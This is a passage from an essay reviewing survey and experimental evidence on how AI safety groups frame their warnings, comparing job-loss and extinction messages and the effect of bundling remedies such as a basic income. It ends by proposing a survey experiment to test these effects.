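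Cost mattered more than any of these additions. Support was 12 points lower for a package that raised a household's energy bill by $35 a month than for one that raised it by $10, enough to cancel the gain from a job guarantee. At $55 a month, support was 21 points lower. Voters might react the same way to a tax on AI use if they expected companies to pass it on to them.

People also preferred packages with sponsors from both parties to those with only Democratic sponsors, and this difference came entirely from Republicans. Hawley's sponsorship of a bill, whatever it contains, is therefore valuable to safety groups.

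### A second climate study disagrees

Renae Marshall and colleagues later found much less benefit from bundling. They asked 2,521 American adults about four climate policies, according to UC Santa Barbara's *Climate change policies lose popularity when combined with pausing regulations*. Some people saw a climate policy alone, while others saw it paired with infrastructure spending, economic redistribution such as higher taxes on the wealthy, a social justice measure such as race and gender quotas for infrastructure contracts, or a pause in new environmental regulations.

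According to Anthropocene Magazine's *When it comes to climate action beware the policy bundle* (2024), pairing climate policy with social justice measures reduced support among conservatives and moderates without raising it among liberals. Pairing it with a pause on regulations reduced support among liberals and moderates without raising it among conservatives. This narrowed the gap between left and right, but only by making climate policy less popular. Redistribution and infrastructure spending barely changed support.

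Participants in the two studies had different tasks, which may explain much of the disagreement. In a conjoint experiment, a Republican who dislikes both packages still has to pick one, and a job guarantee may make one of them less objectionable without making him want it to become law. Marshall's participants judged a policy with or without its addition, which is closer to the decision a legislator's constituents face.

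Economic additions were fairly safe in all the studies. Matt Burgess, who worked on the second study, suggested that this is because the average American is economically liberal and socially conservative. If that holds for AI, calling for retraining should lose safety groups little support, while demands that sound like part of the argument over race and gender could lose them more. The labour letter that three safety groups signed in 2026 may have included both kinds of demand, since it also praised civil rights bills.

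Neither study contradicts Campbell and Kay, because the two studies measured support for policy packages, while Campbell and Kay measured belief in the problem. A group could therefore gain Democratic votes for a package while persuading some Republicans that the danger was invented.

### Do warnings about automation change what people want?

In survey experiments, the political scientist Baobao Zhang told American workers about the effects automation was already having on employment and the effects experts expected. The information convinced them that automation threatened American jobs, but it did not change their preferences on welfare, immigration or trade. The experiments, reported in *No Rage Against the Machines* (2019), tested something close to critics' assumption that frightening people about jobs makes them want a bigger state.

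This is evidence against the hope that fear of automation can build support for redistribution, and against critics who think it does. It also suggests that a group can warn about job losses without pushing its audience to the left. But Zhang ran the experiments before ChatGPT was released, and a few paragraphs in a survey are a weak stimulus compared with a year of headlines or a colleague's dismissal. Losing a job may change people's views on welfare even if reading about job losses does not.

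In 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi published three experiments testing the complaint from the left that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms. The 10,800 participants, in the United States and Britain, read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate harms, or emphasised its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms. Throughout, participants were much more concerned about immediate harms than about catastrophe.

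The distraction charge therefore looks wrong as a claim about public opinion. It could still be right about foundations and legislators, whose money and time are limited in a way that a survey respondent's worries are not. The experiments also tested only one direction, so they don't show whether concern about jobs would crowd out concern about extinction, as Leicht fears.

### Jobs against extinction

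Campaigners have begun to compare the two warnings directly. The most detailed American comparison comes from the Seismic Foundation, a nonprofit that wants to mobilise the public on AI. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested 18 short messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. Each person answered 15 questions. Each question showed four messages and asked which was most and which was least likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition.

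The jobs framing ranked first, with children close behind. Weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, mainly among Trump voters and the oldest respondents. Inequality did poorly except among people aged 25 to 34. Existential risk ranked last overall and last or second to last in most demographic groups.

This ranking shows which messages people prefer, but not whether any of them changes minds, because there was no control group that saw no message. With only three messages per theme, one badly written message can also lower a whole theme's ranking, as happened with mental health. People in the focus groups cared a great deal about jobs but seldom connected their own job with politics, because they thought retraining was their own responsibility. This fits Zhang's finding that fear of automation does not automatically lead people to make demands on the government.

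Social Change Lab, a British research group, came closer to measuring action in a randomised trial of 3,467 British adults in March 2026. Participants read about harms from AI and then reported how willing they were to act. On the trial's index, environmental harms scored 100, job loss 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. More than a quarter of participants later signed a real petition for AI regulation. The group had planned studies in both the United States and Britain, with eight conditions in each, according to Manifund's *How to mobilize people on AI risk*.

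So extinction came last in both countries, while jobs ranked first in one and in the middle in the other. The order probably depends on the wording and on which other harms are listed. People who already want a slowdown may also have different priorities from the general public. In a 2026 poll by JUST Capital, 20% of Americans who supported a pause most wanted it to address AI safety, loss of control or AI causing harm, almost as many as named data privacy.

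If extinction is the danger that moves people least, as these results suggest, it is a poor pretext for redistribution. Someone who wanted a basic income would do better to talk about jobs and leave out superintelligence. But the results also give safety groups a tactical reason to talk more about jobs, so a group that does so may be acting on polling, conviction or both.

Trippenbach and colleagues openly propose starting with harms people recognise and using the resulting pressure to win safety tests, independent audits and liability rules, which would also help against catastrophic risks. They concede that such a campaign could stall at age limits for chatbots, or provoke the industry into calling the whole subject a moral panic.

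### The claim that fear of losing control has halved

At least one safety advocate has cited Seismic as finding that public concern about losing control of AI fell from 67% to 36% in two years. If this is true, it would mean that years of warnings about extinction had failed or even backfired, and would strengthen the case for talking about jobs instead.

The survey behind the claim appears to be the one Seismic carried out in June 2025 with about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. A single survey can't measure a change over two years, so the 67% must come from somewhere else. Seismic Foundation's *On the Razor's Edge* (2025), the survey's press release, reports that 60% worried about AI replacing human relationships and 57% about mass unemployment, but does not mention a fall in concern about control. In November 2025 Trippenbach, who works for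 Seismic, and his colleagues wrote that concern about loss of control was "holding steady" at around 60% in various polls, citing Seismic's own survey as one of them.

A change in wording could produce a fall of this size by itself. Verasight's *People worry AI could dominate humans* reports a summer 2025 survey of 1,509 American adults, in which 69% were concerned about AI dominating humans. That figure includes the 28% who were only "somewhat concerned"; the other 41% were "very" or "extremely" concerned. Someone who compared the broad total from one year with the narrow total from another would find a 28-point fall even if nobody had changed their mind.

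The level of concern also depends on the subject of the question. Verasight's *People worry about losing human oversight of AI* reports that 85% of people in the same survey were concerned about losing this oversight. People seem more likely to worry about a lack of human supervision than about domination by machines, though both are ways of losing control.

The 67% and 36% figures show a trend only if they come from the same question put to comparable samples. Other measures of worry have risen. TechSpot (2026) reports that 71% of Americans told Pew in June 2026 that AI would lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% two years earlier. The share of adults under 30 who think AI does more harm than good rose from 36% to 47% between 2025 and 2026, according to Gallup.

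AI has also become a more prominent issue. Seismic's 2025 respondents ranked it below war, climate change and unemployment. A year later, a poll of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, described by GZERO Media (2026), found that just over a third put AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, more than chose immigration. The polls asked different questions and covered different countries, so the rise may be smaller than it looks.

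### What left-wing and right-wing outlets cover

Most people hear about AI risk from the news rather than from safety organisations. In *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) analysed 7,893 articles that 69 American outlets published between January 2022 and October 2024. They checked a language model's output against articles they had coded by hand, then used the model to find the harms in each article and sort them into the seven domains of the MIT AI Risk Repository. They took ratings of the outlets' politics from the website Media Bias Fact Check.

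| Leaning of outlet | Share of articles covering socioeconomic and environmental risks |
|---|---|
| Left | 36.7% |
| Left-centre | 37.7% |
| Least biased | 35.1% |
| Right-centre | 40.2% |
| Right | 25.7% |

Right-centre outlets covered the subject most, and only the outlets furthest to the right covered it much less, whereas coverage of a left-wing subject should fall steadily from left to right. The outlets furthest to the right supplied only 5.8% of the articles, or about 460, but with that many articles, the 14.5-point gap between them and the right-centre outlets is far too large to be chance.

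The category includes environmental damage and the concentration of power as well as jobs and inequality, so an outlet could score highly by writing about data centres' electricity use without ever mentioning layoffs. The researchers also had to leave out articles behind paywalls, so some of the country's main newspapers may be missing or thinly covered.

Right-wing outlets wrote most about misuse of AI, which appeared in 43.1% of their articles, compared with 36.2% on the left. Much of this coverage described government or developers using AI to push a left-wing agenda, the "woke AI" complaint. Right-wing outlets also covered discrimination and toxicity more than left-wing outlets did (36.1% compared with 24.9%), including the risk that ChatGPT's answers would be skewed against conservatives.

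When right-wing outlets covered failures of AI systems, they wrote about mass harm, extinction and loss of control over civilisation, while left-wing outlets wrote about chatbots with weak safeguards. So at least until late 2024, conservative readers could encounter existential risk in right-wing media. The data ends before Amodei's warning about unemployment and the fight over state AI laws, and coverage may have become more partisan since.

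### How far the climate results apply to AI

By the time researchers ran the climate experiments, Americans had been hearing about global warming from politicians for decades, and most Republicans knew which side supported a carbon tax. They have had much less time to learn which side supports AI safety rules. *What's scaring people about AI?*, by Travis M., reports an American study in which political alignment had no statistically significant effect on overall concern about AI. This fits the polls in which Republicans and Democrats were almost equally worried, though it doesn't prove that there is no difference between them.

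Unsettled opinion about AI could weaken or strengthen solution aversion. Republicans do not yet associate warnings about AI with Democrats, so they may judge the warnings with an open mind. But people who know little about a subject tend to follow politicians they trust, and a few prominent figures could quickly tie AI safety to one party. Trump's statement that AI destroying humanity is a "HOAX" might have this effect. The results of a 2025 experiment could therefore be out of date by 2027.

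Most Republicans already opposed a basic income in 2020, and they can recognise one without knowing anything about AI. Solution aversion should be strongest for familiar demands like this and weakest for job-loss reporting, which few voters have heard of and which has Republican sponsors.

Whether the remedy fits the harm probably also matters. Free college has little to do with carbon emissions, and Republicans may have supported the climate packages less partly because they included something irrelevant. Income support is clearly relevant to mass unemployment, even to people who think it is a bad policy. A group that proposes a basic income alongside a warning about lost jobs may therefore lose fewer conservatives than one that proposes it alongside a warning about bioweapons. This is a guess, but an experiment could test it.

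### A direct test

Nobody seems to have published an experiment on AI that varies the danger, the remedy and the messenger's party together, though one would not be hard to design. Each participant would read a short appeal for compulsory testing of advanced AI models, with the danger, remedy and speaker chosen at random. The appeal would warn about job losses, extinction or both. It would ask for testing alone, or for testing plus a reporting rule, retraining or a basic income. The speaker would be a Republican senator, a Democratic senator or someone with no stated party.

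Participants would then say how likely they thought the danger was, whether they supported compulsory testing, and whether they trusted the organisation behind the appeal. The question about testing must be separate from any question about the basic income. If participants judged the package as a whole, a Republican who disliked the basic income but still wanted the tests would look the same as one who had turned against AI safety altogether.

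The main obstacle is sample size. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference *d* between two groups at the usual level of significance, researchers need roughly 16*p*(1 − *p*)/*d*² people in each group, where *p* is the share who support the measure. If about half support testing and the basic income changes that by five points, each group needs 16 × 0.25 / 0.0025, or 1,600 people, whereas Campbell and Kay's largest experiment had 188 participants in total. Detecting a five-point difference between the effect on Republicans and the effect on Democrats takes twice as many people in each of four groups, about 12,800 in all, and varying the messenger as well would take more.

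A good version would also show half the participants a reply in the style of Sacks, calling the appeal a left-wing power grab, and then contact everyone again some weeks later. A bundle that does well in a survey without opposing messages may do badly in a real campaign, where opponents can point to its most controversial part. If Republican support for testing fell only among people who had seen both the basic income proposal and the reply, a group could keep its message about jobs and drop the demand for a basic income. If support fell just as much among people who had seen the reply after an appeal that mentioned only extinction and testing, leaving out the basic income would not protect the group from the charge.
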